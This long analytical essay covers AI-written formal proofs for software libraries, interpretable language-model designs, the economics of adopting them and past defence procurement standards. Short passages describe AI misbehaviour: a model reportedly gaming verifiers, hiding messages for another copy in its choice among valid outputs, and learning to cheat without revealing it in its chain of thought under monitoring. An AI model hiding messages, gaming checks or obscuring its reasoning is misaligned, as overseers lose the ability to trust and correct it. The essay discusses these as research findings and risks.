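A year later, Dalrymple's expectation about frontier models looked right. Anthropic and its partner Theorem reported in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (22 October 2026) that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone undetected for years.

The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source*). Fuzzing means feeding a program huge numbers of odd inputs and watching for a crash. Each fuzz test has an entry point, a small program that passes the input to the library. *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that, for each entry point, the proofs establish that the program exits normally, without a crash or memory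 error, on any input under 64 megabytes. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so fuzzing could never try them all. Claude worked on the compiled code, the instructions that the processor runs, so the proofs also account for mistakes by the compiler.

The guarantee assumes a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system, and it covers only the tested entry points of each library. An image-decoding library could return the wrong image every time and still pass, because the specification requires only that it not crash.

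That narrowness helps explain how the project reached so many libraries. "Does not crash" is a sensible requirement for any program, so nobody has to work out what the program is for. Translation has the same advantage, since the original serves as the specification for the copy. In Theorem's *lf-lean*, a project that translated formal code into Lean, software generated the specifications for all 1,276 translations without human judgement. Theorem estimates that the verification alone would have taken people two and a half years of labour. A new program for a hospital or an airline has no original to match, so somebody must decide what it should do.

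Claude, an end-to-end model, produced machine-checked guarantees of a kind that Russell hoped would favour different designs. Under EASA's proposed rule for tools, a regulated supplier could use such proofs without qualifying Claude, as long as the proofs covered everything the supplier relied on. Keles (2026) writes in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that AI has made formal verification mainstream, but remains wary of the label "formally verified" because systems described that way can still have bugs. Demand for proof in regulated niches may therefore increase sales of opaque models, because they have become good at writing proofs.

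The demand could still affect how developers train their models. Dalrymple told ARIA that frontier companies were eager for new training tasks and might use the programme's open-source tools for them. A proof checker is harder for a model to game than a set of tests, because a proof has to cover every case, while a model can tailor its code to pass the tests. But by 2026 Dalrymple was urging companies to stop training models by reinforcement learning on automatically verified rewards, and blamed that method for the dishonesty of o3, an older OpenAI model. According to the podcast's notes, the model had learned to game the verifiers. A sound proof checker removes much of that risk, but a model could still learn to exploit a loose specification, as with the empty list of patients.

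### What the checks leave unknown

A proof shows that an output meets its specification, but not why the model chose that output over others that would also have passed. If 1,024 designs for a face mask all meet the requirements, a model can convey ten bits of information by choosing among them, and with a longer design it could hide a whole message for another copy of itself. Dalrymple proposes ranking perhaps fifty further criteria, such as the smoothest shape, as tiebreakers until only one answer is best, and requiring the model to prove that it has found that answer. The model's goals can then affect only whether it gives the answer.

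Few tasks allow this. Dalrymple guesses that between 5% and 12% of GDP comes from work for which people could write such a specification. He gave this estimate in conversation, but it carries some weight because he spent years promoting the approach. For other work, a looser specification can still rule out particular harms, but the outcome depends more on the model's goals and competence.

Ammann's programme has the same dependence. It assumes that AI agents can do much of the verification without anyone trusting them blindly. Ammann lists how much they can help as an open question, since that depends on how aligned and reliable they are, and asks whether frontier models will stay reasonably steerable through 2030. The risk is especially high when AI helps write the specification, because a checker will accept a valid proof even if the specification is wrong. The programme is therefore funding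 tools that look for counterexamples and hidden assumptions in specifications before people approve them.

For many tasks that customers give to general-purpose models, the best available check covers only part of the result. When a model summarises a patient's record, a program can confirm that every figure in the summary appears in the record, but not that the summary includes everything the doctor needs, because nobody can define that in advance for every patient. Similarly, when an agent organises a conference, fixed rules can cap its spending at £10,000 and limit its emails to approved addresses, but they can't determine whether it chose a good hotel or made the choice for the customer's benefit.

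## What inspectability costs and when a developer would adopt it everywhere

Automatic checks cover only part of the work when a model summarises a patient's record or organises a conference. A buyer who wants more assurance might prefer a language model whose workings people can read. Researchers have built several, and *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, sorts them under five design principles, including concept alignment and sparsity. All the models described here are far smaller than frontier models. Their makers put the cost of readability at between almost nothing and a thousand times the usual computing bill. Frontier developers have cheaper ways to serve regulated customers, so they would build this way for every customer only if the cost were near the bottom of that range.

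### Models built around named concepts

A concept bottleneck is a layer in a network where each unit stands for a concept that people named in advance. The network has to pass its decision through this layer, so anyone can see which concepts produced it. In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) first applied the idea to classifying text, such as sorting restaurant reviews into positive and negative. They asked ChatGPT for relevant concepts, such as "Overpriced", and used a separate model to score how closely each review matched each concept. They then trained the network to reproduce those scores and a final layer to add them up with fixed weights, as a credit scorecard adds up points.

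On four standard datasets, the readable classifiers' accuracy was within 0.6 of a percentage point of an ordinary model's, and on two of them it was slightly higher. People can also edit the classifiers. When the researchers switched off the concept "Overpriced", 2,726 test reviews went from negative to positive, and another model classified 79% of these as complaining about prices.

Writing text is harder, because no list of concepts covers everything a model needs to choose the next word. Sun and colleagues therefore started from Llama 3 8B, an open model with 8 billion weights, and added a group of unnamed units beside the named ones. Because the final layer could then have ignored the named units, they trained the unnamed ones to carry no information about the named concepts. They measured fluency by perplexity, which is how improbable the new text was under the original Llama (lower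 is better). The readable model did worse than an ordinary fine-tuned one on three of the four datasets, and its perplexity on restaurant reviews was about twice as high (13.0 against 6.6). Sun and colleagues consider such differences unimportant, since garbled text can score around 500. The readable part was also very small, with only four topics in the version trained on news (world, sport, business and technology).

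A regulated buyer may need a model that is not only readable but also restricted to permitted grounds. An insurer's staff, for example, can decide who caused a car accident based on who ran a red light, but must ignore a driver's nationality. Kenny and Shah (2024), in *Regulation of Language Models With Interpretability*, built a classifier for one insurer that could use only eight concepts defined by an expert. Its accuracy was 60.8%, against 68.7% for a black-box model. On a public set of beer reviews, the same method reduced accuracy from 84.2% to 77.4%. When Kenny and Shah let the network find its own concepts, the best version slightly beat the black box on the insurance data and came within half a point of it on the beer reviews. Most of the lost accuracy therefore came from restricting the model to approved concepts, and very little from making it readable. The approved concepts were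 also hard to label consistently, since two teams of human labellers agreed on only 61% of them.

Guide Labs, a company that builds interpretable models, has taken the idea furthest. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) announced an 8-billion-parameter model in February, trained on 1.35 trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe how the company did it. They first had software label more than a trillion tokens of text with over 33,000 concepts. They then trained the model with a concept module between the main network and the output, so that the score of each possible next word $y$ is an exact sum:

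$$\text{score}(y) = \sum_{i} k_i\,w_{iy} + \sum_{j} u_j\,v_{jy} + \varepsilon_y$$

Here $k_i$ is the strength of named concept $i$ and $w_{iy}$ is how much that concept favours the word. The $u_j$ and $v_{jy}$ do the same for unnamed concepts, and $\varepsilon_y$ is the part of the score that neither kind of concept accounts for. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "aspirin" scores 5.0, made up of 2.1 from "cardiology", 1.4 from "medication", 1.0 from unnamed concepts and 0.5 left over. A user who suppresses "cardiology" reduces the score to 2.9 without retraining. In the finished model, each word uses at most 32 named concepts and 128 unnamed ones.

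The module accounts for 4% of the parameters, and Madsen and colleagues calculate that it would take less than 1% at frontier scale. They also trained families of smaller models with and without the module, over a thousandfold range of compute, and found only a "small, fixed" offset. They describe it as a shift in the exponents of a scaling law, however, and the effect of a fixed shift in an exponent grows with compute. A shift of 0.02 changes the quantity it governs by 15% over a thousandfold increase in compute and by 32% over a millionfold increase.

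Steerling scores within about 10% of the average of open models of similar size that were trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. That comparison can't isolate how much readability lowers performance, because the shortfall could come from the module, the smaller amount of training computation, or Steerling's less common way of generating text, which is to fill in masked words. Its absolute scores are low. After a second round of training, it solved 8.5% of the problems in HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises. Most of that reflects its size and training data, but it means nobody has yet measured how much the module would lower the performance of a model like the one that wrote proofs for 123 software libraries.

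The large training run also had problems that the small experiments had not predicted. In its final third, the named and unnamed parts of the module began to carry overlapping information, which makes their sum harder to interpret. A late version of the model ignored about a third of the rarer concepts, however strongly the researchers pushed them. The researchers added training that taught the model to respond to these concepts, and the second round reduced the overlap measure by 19%. Guide Labs reports that readability improves with scale. Its small-scale results support this, but the company has a commercial interest in the claim, and there has been only one large run.

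Everything below the module is still an ordinary network, so the sum shows which concepts favoured "aspirin" but not how the network arrived at those concepts. A commenter in a forum thread about the release of *Steerling-8B* objects that training a model to match concept labels could make it look interpretable even if the labelled concepts had no effect on its decisions. The exact sum partly answers this objection, since the concepts do set the score, but it doesn't guarantee that a unit labelled "medication" tracks only medication.

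### Models with most of their connections removed

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to make a network simple enough to read without naming any concepts in advance. In an ordinary transformer, the kind of network behind nearly all language models, almost all the weights are non-zero, so every unit mixes signals from many others. The researchers trained small models on Python code and forced most of the weights to zero, leaving about one in 1,000 non-zero in the sparsest model. For each of 20 simple tasks, they deleted as much of the network as they could while keeping its performance on that task. The remaining "circuit" was on average about 16 times smaller than the circuit in an ordinary model of similar ability.

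One task is to close a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One sparse model does this with a circuit of 12 nodes and nine connections. One neuron detects the opening mark, another records whether it is single or double, and a later component finds the mark and copies its kind to the end of the string. Another circuit decides whether a list is nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far. The researchers inferred that a very long list would dilute the average and cause mistakes, and it did. Long lists also fooled ordinary models of similar ability, so studying the sparse circuit had helped the researchers find a fault in models that nobody could read.

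Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power, in training and in use, as ordinary models of comparable ability. They consider it infeasible to train a frontier model this way, and would aim for the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020. Even in small models, each of the three circuits they examined by hand took a researcher about a day. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extends the result to single weights, showing that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights in sparse models can be explained one at a time, far more than in ordinary models.

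Keeping the weights and limiting the signals that pass between them takes less compute. *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (Mack, Tou and colleagues, 2026) does this by letting only a few of a very large set of possible features through at each layer. Each feature is a direction in the network's internal space. Storing millions of directions would take too much fast memory, so the chip computes each one from the feature's number. Each coordinate of a direction checks certain binary digits of that number and is plus if they contain an even number of ones, minus if odd. Feature 5 is 101 in binary, so a coordinate that checks the first and last digits would be plus, and one that checks only the first would be minus. With 2,048 coordinates, any two directions overlap by at most about 0.045, on a scale where identical directions overlap by 1, so features rarely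 interfere with each other.

Mack and colleagues trained models of 200 million and 1.3 billion parameters. The larger one needed 20 billion tokens to perform about as well as an ordinary model trained on 3 billion, and they estimated the total cost of training at 8 to 14 times that of an ordinary model. People still have to work out what each of the model's features means. However, the later computation uses only the features that get through, whereas tools applied to a finished network may find features that the network doesn't use.

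Kerce and Fox (2026), in *The Dual-Stream Transformer*, report much smaller performance losses from a milder change that separates two kinds of information that ordinary transformers mix. Prediction error rose by 8% in the most readable version and 2.5% in the version they recommend, but their models had only 29 million parameters.

None of these designs has been shown to make a model's goals readable. A concept unit labelled "deception" would presumably respond to a story about a con artist, so its activation would be weak evidence that the model is deceiving the person it is writing for. Sun and colleagues' harmful-query unit usefully detects dangerous requests, but these reflect the user's aims rather than the model's. Goals that persist across a long task would probably involve many components at once, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that capable models may perform complex tasks in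 ways that "fundamentally defy simple description". So these designs could satisfy a bank that wants to know which concepts affected a decision and still leave open the question that worries Russell.

### Four ways to serve two markets

Suppose a frontier developer earns $G$ a year from general customers and could earn up to $R$ a year from regulated ones. If it sold everyone an inspectable model, it would win all of $R$ but lose a share $d$ of $G$ (the performance penalty), because general customers would get a weaker or more expensive model. It could instead keep its end-to-end model for general customers and build a second, inspectable model for regulated ones, at a yearly cost of $F$. Or it could put an assurance layer around the end-to-end model, at a yearly cost of $S$, and win a share $s$ of the regulated revenue.

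It will sell an inspectable design to everyone only if that beats all three alternatives. Compared with ignoring regulated customers, it gains $R$ and loses $dG$. Compared with two designs, it saves $F$ and loses $dG$. Compared with the assurance layer, it saves $S$, gains the regulated revenue that the layer would have missed, $(1-s)R$, and again loses $dG$. All three comparisons favour the inspectable design only if

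$$dG < \min\{\,R,\;\; F,\;\; (1-s)R + S\,\}$$

The table shows this calculation for three sets of illustrative numbers. In all three, general revenue is 90, regulated revenue is 10, and the layer costs 0.5.

| Option | Yearly payoff | Good layer ($s=0.8$, $F=2$) | Perfect layer ($s=1$, $F=2$) | Useless layer, costly second design ($s=0$, $F=20$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end only | $G$ | 90 | 90 | 90 |
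| Inspectable everywhere | $(1-d)G+R$ | $100-90d$ | $100-90d$ | $100-90d$ |
| Two designs | $G+R-F$ | 98 | 98 | 80 |
| End-to-end plus layer | $G+sR-S$ | 97.5 | 99.5 | 89.5 |
| Largest $d$ at which inspectable everywhere wins | | 2.2% | 0.6% | 11.1% |

With a good layer, the developer would adopt the inspectable design everywhere only if it cost less than 2.2% of general revenue. At a penalty of 5%, that option would earn 95.5, less than building two designs. With a perfect layer the limit falls to about 0.6%, because the inspectable design then saves only the 0.5 that the layer costs. In the last column neither alternative is available, and the limit is still only 11.1%, the ratio of regulated to general revenue, because even a very strict niche can't make a developer give up more general revenue than the niche is worth.

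The model favors the inspectable design by assuming that it would win every regulated customer. Suppose it won 90% of $R$, while the layer won 80%. Its advantage over the layer would shrink to 1 plus the 0.5 saved, and the limit on the performance penalty would be 1.7%. If it won only 70%, the layer would be the better choice even with no performance penalty. That is plausible, because Aidoc's triage tool and UpDoc's insulin app both reached the market without a readable model, and a frontier developer with an inspectable network would still have to supply the data and testing evidence that EASA and FDA ask for.

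### What the numbers might be

Frontier developers don't seem to publish what they earn from regulated uses, so the share of revenue at stake is hard to estimate. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, or $68 billion a year at that rate, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026), which drew on a securities filing. If a tenth came from regulated uses, a 2.2% limit on the rest would be about $1.4 billion a year.

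A breakdown of sales by industry wouldn't give $R$, because regulated companies also buy products that nobody has to approve. When a bank pays for a coding assistant, for example, the payment belongs in $G$. Banks have so far used language models mostly for searching, drafting and programming, so the true $R$ is probably much smaller than the sales to banks, hospitals and airlines suggest, which would lower the limits that depend on it. The cost of a second design may also be well below 2, because a model that serves one niche needn't be of frontier size. With $F=0.2$, the limit would be about 0.2%.

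The extra compute that readable models need can be converted roughly into months of lag, and from there into lost revenue. If the compute behind the best models grows fourfold each year, a design that needs 8 times the compute for the same ability is 18 months behind, and one that needs 100 times is more than three years behind. If each month of lag costs a developer 2% of its general revenue, the 2.2% limit allows a lag of about five weeks, or roughly 14% more compute. Both assumptions are guesses, and a lag might cost far more if customers can switch easily. But the ParityTransformer and the weight-sparse models exceed the limit by so much that better guesses would hardly matter.

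Steerling could conceivably meet it. A module that takes less than 1% of the parameters and adds a small, constant overhead might fit within a 14% allowance, if Guide Labs' results hold for models trained with thousands of times as much computing power. The results would also have to hold after the later training that turns a text predictor into an agent, which provides much of what customers pay for.

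### How the penalty could fall, or fail to

Researchers have already reduced the penalty. Gao and colleagues estimated it at 100 to 1,000 times in November 2025, and Mack and colleagues at 8 to 14 times in July 2026. Part of the difference comes from making the network less readable, since sparse weights give a fuller account of the computation than sparse signals do. Mack and colleagues call their design a middle ground.

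A developer could pay for further progress, but the potential reward is small. In the table's first case, an inspectable design with no penalty would earn 100 a year, against 98 for two designs, so reducing $d$ to zero is worth only 2 a year to the developer. With a perfect layer, it is worth only 0.5. If the penalty starts at 20% and falls by a fifth each time the industry doubles its experience with the design, getting it below 2.2% would take about ten doublings, or a thousand times the initial experience. The developer would have to fund those doublings while end-to-end models continued to improve.

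A technology can win in this way without being the better one. W. Brian Arthur showed this in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), using a model in which each adoption makes a technology more attractive to the next adopter. Suppose an end-to-end model is worth 10 to its first adopter and gains 0.1 with each further adoption, while an inspectable one starts at 8 but gains 0.3. The first adopter chooses the end-to-end model, and so does everyone after. After 50 adoptions the end-to-end model is worth 15, but the inspectable one would have been worth 23 with as many adoptions. No single adopter gains by switching, because the inspectable design is still worth only 8.

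Computer hardware can have a similar effect. In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), Sara Hooker argued that research ideas often succeed because they suit the available hardware and software, whatever their merits. Graphics chips are good at multiplying full tables of numbers but gain little when most of the entries are scattered zeros, which accounts for part of the cost of weight-sparse models. Mack and colleagues designed around the problem by giving their sparse signals feature directions that a chip can compute on the spot instead of loading from slow memory. Steerling avoids most of the difficulty because its main network is an ordinary transformer. Lock-in is therefore a weaker obstacle for designs that add a readable part to the existing recipe than for designs that replace it.

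Competition also affects $d$. A developer that adopts an inspectable design alone loses customers to rivals with stronger models, so its penalty might be 20%. If all developers adopted it together, customers couldn't switch, and each developer would lose only the sales that depend on the extra capability, perhaps 2%. A requirement on every frontier developer, like the one Russell wants, could therefore change the design where demand from a niche would not. It would also put general revenue at stake, and a developer that could sell nothing without an inspectable design would accept a penalty of 50%, unless it could change the rule or leave the market.

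A firm might not want to make its AI fully readable even if doing so were free. Mohammadi, Malik and colleagues (2022), in *Regulating eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) May Harm Consumers*, modelled two firms that sell an AI-based product, such as loans, and compete on quality, price and how fully they explain decisions. Customers differ in how much they value quality and in the kind of explanation they prefer. Requiring both firms to explain everything could leave firms and customers worse off, even when explanations were free. Firms that can offer different levels of explanation can avoid a price war and suit different customers. Mohammadi and colleagues also found that a firm can profit from explanations only if its quality is high, even in a market that cares more about explanations than about quality. Their model concerns explanations given to consumers, which a firm can often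 add without changing its AI's architecture, so it is only indirectly relevant to the choice between designs.

Liability could instead favor using an inspectable model everywhere. Suppose general customers' use of the end-to-end model would cost the developer 3 a year more in expected damages than the same use of an inspectable one. All three alternatives use the end-to-end model for general customers, so each limit rises by 3. In the first case, the largest tolerable penalty rises from 2.2% to 5.6%. However, inspectability could either lower or raise damages, because it might make harm rarer or might give a claimant a record showing that a forbidden concept affected the decision. Courts also might not hold the model developer responsible at all.

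### A restraint that came from the laboratories

Banks and hospitals had little to do with the clearest case of developers limiting the design of general-purpose models to keep them readable. Many models now write out intermediate steps in ordinary language, called a chain of thought, before they answer. On hard problems the model needs this text as working memory, so a person or another model that reads it may spot a plan to cheat. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by Tomek Korbak and colleagues from several laboratories including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, argues that developers should try to preserve this opportunity. It recommends that they measure how well a monitor can follow a model's reasoning and consider the result when they decide how to train and release models.

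They also described ways to lose it. Long training by trial and error might push the text away from ordinary language, or a developer might move to an architecture that reasons in internal numbers and writes nothing down. Training directly on the text is also a risk. In an OpenAI experiment reported in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Bowen Baker and colleagues penalised a model for writing that it intended to cheat, and it learned to cheat without writing so. The forum objection to Steerling rests on the same worry, that training a model to look right to an inspector can teach it only to look right.

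A chain of thought doesn't make a network inspectable by design, because the text may omit what drove the answer and nobody can edit the model's goals through it. But preserving it does restrict architecture for every customer, since the developer has to avoid models that reason silently. Developers have accepted this restriction easily because the text came as a by-product of making models more capable, so $d$ was close to zero. The choice would become difficult if silent reasoning became much cheaper. If written reasoning then cost 5% of general revenue, a developer in the table's first case would earn 95.5 by keeping it for everyone, against 98 with two designs. It would give up written reasoning for general customers unless it valued the safety benefit at more than 2.5 a year.

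In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey wrote that Anthropic's interpretability team was turning from a full account of how networks work towards safety research that could produce results within 18 months. The full account had proved difficult, while tools that translate a model's internal activity into text were progressing well enough to support monitors on Anthropic's systems in use. The team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defence. At OpenAI, Gao and colleagues hope to use sparse models to explain ordinary ones. They train a sparse model beside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate between the two. In early tests, changing one readable unit altered the ordinary model's output as they expected.

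Both lines of research aim to read end-to-end models rather than replace them. If such monitors satisfied a bank or a hospital, they would raise $s$, the share of regulated revenue that a developer can win without changing its design. At $s=1$ the limit on $d$ is 0.6%, so better tools for reading ordinary networks would weaken the commercial case for building inspectable models.

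## Past attempts by government buyers to set a technology's general design

The arithmetic of the four options suggests that a frontier developer would adopt an inspectable design for every customer only if it cost very little. That arithmetic used invented revenue figures, but there are also historical cases to consider. In the 1980s the US Department of Defense tried and failed to change how the whole computer industry built operating systems and how programmers wrote software. An earlier attempt with the programming language COBOL succeeded, and military and space buyers also helped to establish integrated circuits and the light-water nuclear reactor.

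### An operating system small enough to check

By 1970 one computer could serve many users at once, and the armed forces wanted to do classified and unclassified work on the same machine. The Air Force's Military Airlift Command ran a mostly unclassified cargo and passenger service but occasionally flew secret missions. Lipner's *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* recounts that the command asked for a computer that could store information about those missions while people without security clearance used it. A Defense Department panel had just concluded that no one could build such a system with the technology of the time.

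Ordinary file permissions don't solve the problem. Suppose an officer with a Secret clearance runs a route-planning program that an enemy agent helped to write. The program needs to open a secret flight plan, but it also quietly copies the plan into a file that anyone can read. The computer allows this because the program has the officer's permissions and the officer may write to that file. The researchers' solution was mandatory control, in which the system labels every file and prevents a program that has read a Secret file from writing to a file with a lower label, even if the user wants it to.

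Such a rule is only as reliable as the software that enforces it, and nobody could check a whole operating system. Air Force researchers proposed enforcing the rule in a security kernel, a small core that handles every request for data and is simple enough to analyse completely. People could then inspect both the rule and the code that applied it. The design also constrained architecture, because a company with an existing operating system would usually have to rebuild it around the kernel.

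At first the government paid contractors to build secure computer systems. In the late 1970s Stephen Walker, a Pentagon official, set out instead to get security built into the products that computer companies sold to everyone. The Defense Department would publish criteria, companies would meet them, and government staff would rate the results. The criteria, known as the Orange Book after the colour of the cover, came out in August 1983 and became a department standard in December 1985.

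| Class | Main addition | Ratings, 1984–1998 |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | Users log in and control access to their files | 1 |
| C2 | The system logs what each person does | 32 |
| B1 | Labels and mandatory control for a defined set of users and files | 28 |
| B2 | Mandatory control throughout, with a formal model of the security rules | 6 |
| B3 | A minimal core that checks every access | 5 |
| A1 | A formal specification of the design, verified against the model | 4 |

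The counts come from Lipner's data and include repeat ratings of some products. A system that failed to reach C1 got a D.

A company could reach C2 or B1 by adding functions to a mature product, but from B2 upwards it generally had to restructure the product. Class A1 required formal verification of the design, but not proof that the code matched the specification. Early drafts included a class A2 that required this proof, but the final version left it out because nobody could meet it.

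The National Computer Security Center, the unit of the National Security Agency (NSA) that awarded the ratings, expected companies to start at C2 and move up to higher ratings. Its staff called B1 "training wheels" for mandatory access control.

### Why a rating took years

A company submitted a product, and a team of government and contractor staff evaluated it free of charge. They read the design documents, tested the security functions and decided whether the product met every requirement of its class. The requirements were much less precise than their writers had thought. Schaefer, the centre's former chief scientist, says in his memoir *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?* that the writers often disagreed among themselves when evaluators asked what a phrase meant.

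For example, C2 required users to be able to control access to "named objects", such as files. Two running programs can also pass messages through a channel in memory. If that channel was a named object, the company had to add permissions and logging to it. The centre treated its answers to such questions as precedents and took anywhere from weeks to years to reach each one. Meanwhile, the company could either wait or guess and risk having to redesign the product later. Schaefer adds that the answers nearly always brought new requirements, which people in the business called criteria creep.

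IBM was the first vendor to be surprised by its rating. An early draft had named RACF, IBM's access control package, as an example of C2, but in 1984 the centre rated it C1. Lipner remembers a dispute over clearing old data from storage before reuse, which IBM's engineers thought would slow the system too much. Schaefer remembers that IBM's customers wanted to switch off the log to gain speed. In both accounts, a requirement that suited the government would have made the product worse for other buyers.

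By 1990 the centre was completing about five evaluations a year, according to "Why the Security Market Has Not Worked Well", a chapter of the National Research Council's *Computers at Risk* (1991). Companies took three to six years to develop and release a product, and the evaluation came late in that period, so a rating sometimes arrived after a newer version had replaced the product. If computers double in power every two years, then after a five-year wait for a rating, the newest hardware is nearly six times as powerful as the system's own. *Computers at Risk* proposed that independent experts review designs early and then rely on reports from the field. FDA is now considering similar monitoring of generative AI after launch.

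Evaluation was free, but preparing for it was very expensive. Smith, an engineer, worked on a system called LOCK. His talk *TCSEC* (Smith, 2013) put the labour on its trusted core at 211,000 hours, or more than 100 person-years. LOCK was built to A1 standards but never completed an evaluation. Its software was hard to move to newer machines, and the NSA, which had funded the work, didn't want to pay for it again. The armed forces did use a LOCK-based mail filter to pass email between classified and less classified networks. In a 90-day study of the filter, ordinary testing found far more flaws than formal methods did. Smith's explanation is that formal methods find only the kinds of flaw that people set them up to find.

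### A success that Digital chose not to sell

Digital Equipment Corporation, then one of the largest US computer makers, began work on an A1 system in 1981. Its VAX security kernel divided one computer into several simulated ones. Each ran a copy of an ordinary Digital operating system at its own security level, and data could pass between them only through the kernel. Customers could keep their software, and evaluators needed to trust only the kernel, which had almost 50,000 statements. The kernel was closer to what would now be called an assurance layer than to a new operating system.

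The developers worked in a locked laboratory and kept their machine there in a locked cage, off the company network. They had a prototype by 1984. Tests at customers' sites in late 1989 went well, and the engineers were confident of an A1 rating, although they hadn't finished the formal specification. Digital cancelled the product in 1990, after Lipner, the manager responsible, decided that sales would never repay the remaining cost.

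The delay accounts for much of that. The kernel ran on a VAX model near the end of its life, which was slow and expensive compared with newer ones. To save time, the developers had left out support for Ethernet, which customers wanted, and many of those customers were replacing shared computers with workstations. Honeywell's experience supports the decision, though some people on the project thought there were enough buyers anyway, and Lipner has a reason to defend it. Honeywell earned the first A1 rating with a system called SCOMP and sold fewer than 30. When it planned a successor, its marketing staff estimated that A1 would enlarge the market by at most 5% over B3, so the company gave up the formal work.

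Export law also discouraged companies from building the secure systems that another part of the government wanted. Every foreign sale of a system rated B3 or higher needed government approval under the rules for munitions. The National Academies found that officials had granted every application in the previous three years, about 15 a year. The delay and uncertainty still deterred companies, because the large ones earned half or more of their revenue abroad. A company that built a B3 kernel into its main product would have needed approval for every foreign sale of that product.

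Government buyers did not insist on rated systems either. The National Academies committee looked at 30 requests for proposals from 1989 and found that only 13 specified the centre's standards or those of its civilian counterpart, while five had no security requirement. The Air Force dropped a C2 requirement for personal computers because no product met it. Schaefer describes a procurement officer who rejected a B2 requirement as anticompetitive because only Multics, a system designed for security at MIT and elsewhere, could have met it. This is a problem for any buyer who wants to lead a market, because a requirement that only one company can meet looks like favouritism, and one that every company already meets changes nothing. Schaefer also admits that the centre couldn't get its own director to use the products it had rated.

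The committee concluded that federal policy had produced a "two-tiered market". Agencies that handled classified information, and their suppliers, were likely to want rated systems. Other buyers, who made up most of the market, settled for simpler safeguards.

### What the lower classes changed

In 1987 the government adopted a less demanding policy, with the slogan "C2 by '92", which required federal agencies to use C2 systems for classified or sensitive work on shared computers. This worked much better. Most companies submitted their standard operating systems for C2 evaluation, and soon an agency could hardly buy a commercial system that had not been evaluated. The centre issued 28 of its 76 ratings in 1994 and 1995.

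Ordinary operating systems now normally include personal logins, file permissions, activity logs and the clearing of reused storage. Lipner leaves open whether companies would have added these features anyway. Some surely would have, since banks and payroll departments also need to know who changed a file, and mainframe customers were buying access control software before the Orange Book. The policy may have brought the features sooner and to more products.

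A C2 rating was weak evidence that a system could withstand an attack. In 1996, Windows NT's C2 rating applied only to a machine with no network connection and its floppy drives disabled. Lipner notes that when people began hunting for flaws in commercial software in the late 1990s, products rated under the Orange Book's international successor did no better than unrated ones. In 2014 the US scheme stopped evaluating whole operating systems because the benefit didn't justify the cost.

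Mandatory control lasted longer than Lipner's account suggests. Commercial customers in the 1980s had little use for rules about secrecy labels, and a Navy experiment found a message system that enforced them almost unusable. In 2000 the NSA released SELinux, which adds mandatory rules to the Linux operating system, and Android has enforced such rules on phones since 2014. Android uses them to protect the rest of the phone from a compromised app, a threat that ordinary users face. Android adopted the rules without the small kernel or the proofs.

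### Ada

The Defense Department also tried to standardize the programming language of its software. *Ada and Beyond* (National Research Council, 1997) repeats an estimate that the department's systems used at least 450 languages and dialects in the 1970s. Often only the company that had written a system could maintain it. The department decided to create a single language for the software inside weapons and other equipment, and Ada became a standard in 1983.

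Ada makes programmers state their intentions so that a compiler can check them. A programmer can declare altitudes and speeds as different kinds of number, and the compiler will reject any line that adds the two. If the programmer declares that an altitude lies between 0 and 60,000 feet, the program will raise an error when a calculation gives 70,000. A program in C, the main alternative, will normally continue with the wrong number. Ada makes some mistakes easier to find and the programmer's meaning easier to read, but it doesn't prove that a program is correct.

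In 1983 the Department of Defense required Ada for new mission-critical software, and in 1987 it extended the rule to most of the software it bought or wrote. A project could get a waiver to use another approved language by showing that it would be cheaper over the software's life. The National Research Council's committee counted 31 waivers since 1992. By 1994 only a third of mission-critical code in comparable languages was in Ada, and 22% was in C, which had never been on the approved list. The committee concluded that many projects had ignored the rule. Other managers used Ada where it didn't suit the job because they feared that requesting a waiver would reflect badly on them. If everyone had followed the rule, the offices that judged waivers could not have handled all the requests.

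Outside defence, few people took up the language. The committee reported these figures for the United States in the mid-1990s:

- Ada accounted for about 2% of all computer applications in use.
- Of 1.92 million professional programmers, 90,000 worked in Ada, which is under 5%.
- In two newspapers' job advertisements, under 3% of the mentions of programming languages and tools were of Ada, against more than 23% each for C and C++.
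- Six of the 53 leading computer science departments taught it.

Compilers were a large part of Ada's trouble. The language was hard to translate into machine code, and for several years after its release in 1980 no compiler was good enough for production work. The next ones were slow, unreliable and expensive. C compilers were easier to write and had more buyers, so they usually came out first for each new chip. Companies that sold databases or graphical interfaces also supported C first, and their Ada customers waited months or years. Programmers who wanted jobs outside defence had good reason to learn another language.

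These disadvantages grew as the commercial software industry outgrew the Defense Department, which was a dominant buyer when it planned Ada but only a large one by 1997. Commercial growth steadily increased the supply of tools and trained people that Ada projects had to do without.

A National Research Council committee thought that Ada produced better weapons software at a lower lifetime cost, though it conceded that the data alone couldn't settle this. Two of its members came from firms that sold Ada products. The committee recommended that the Defense Department keep requiring Ada for warfighting software, drop the requirement elsewhere, and spend about $15 million a year on Ada tools. If the department wouldn't spend the money, the committee recommended dropping the requirement altogether. In April 1997 Emmett Paige, the assistant secretary in charge, ended the requirement for all software.

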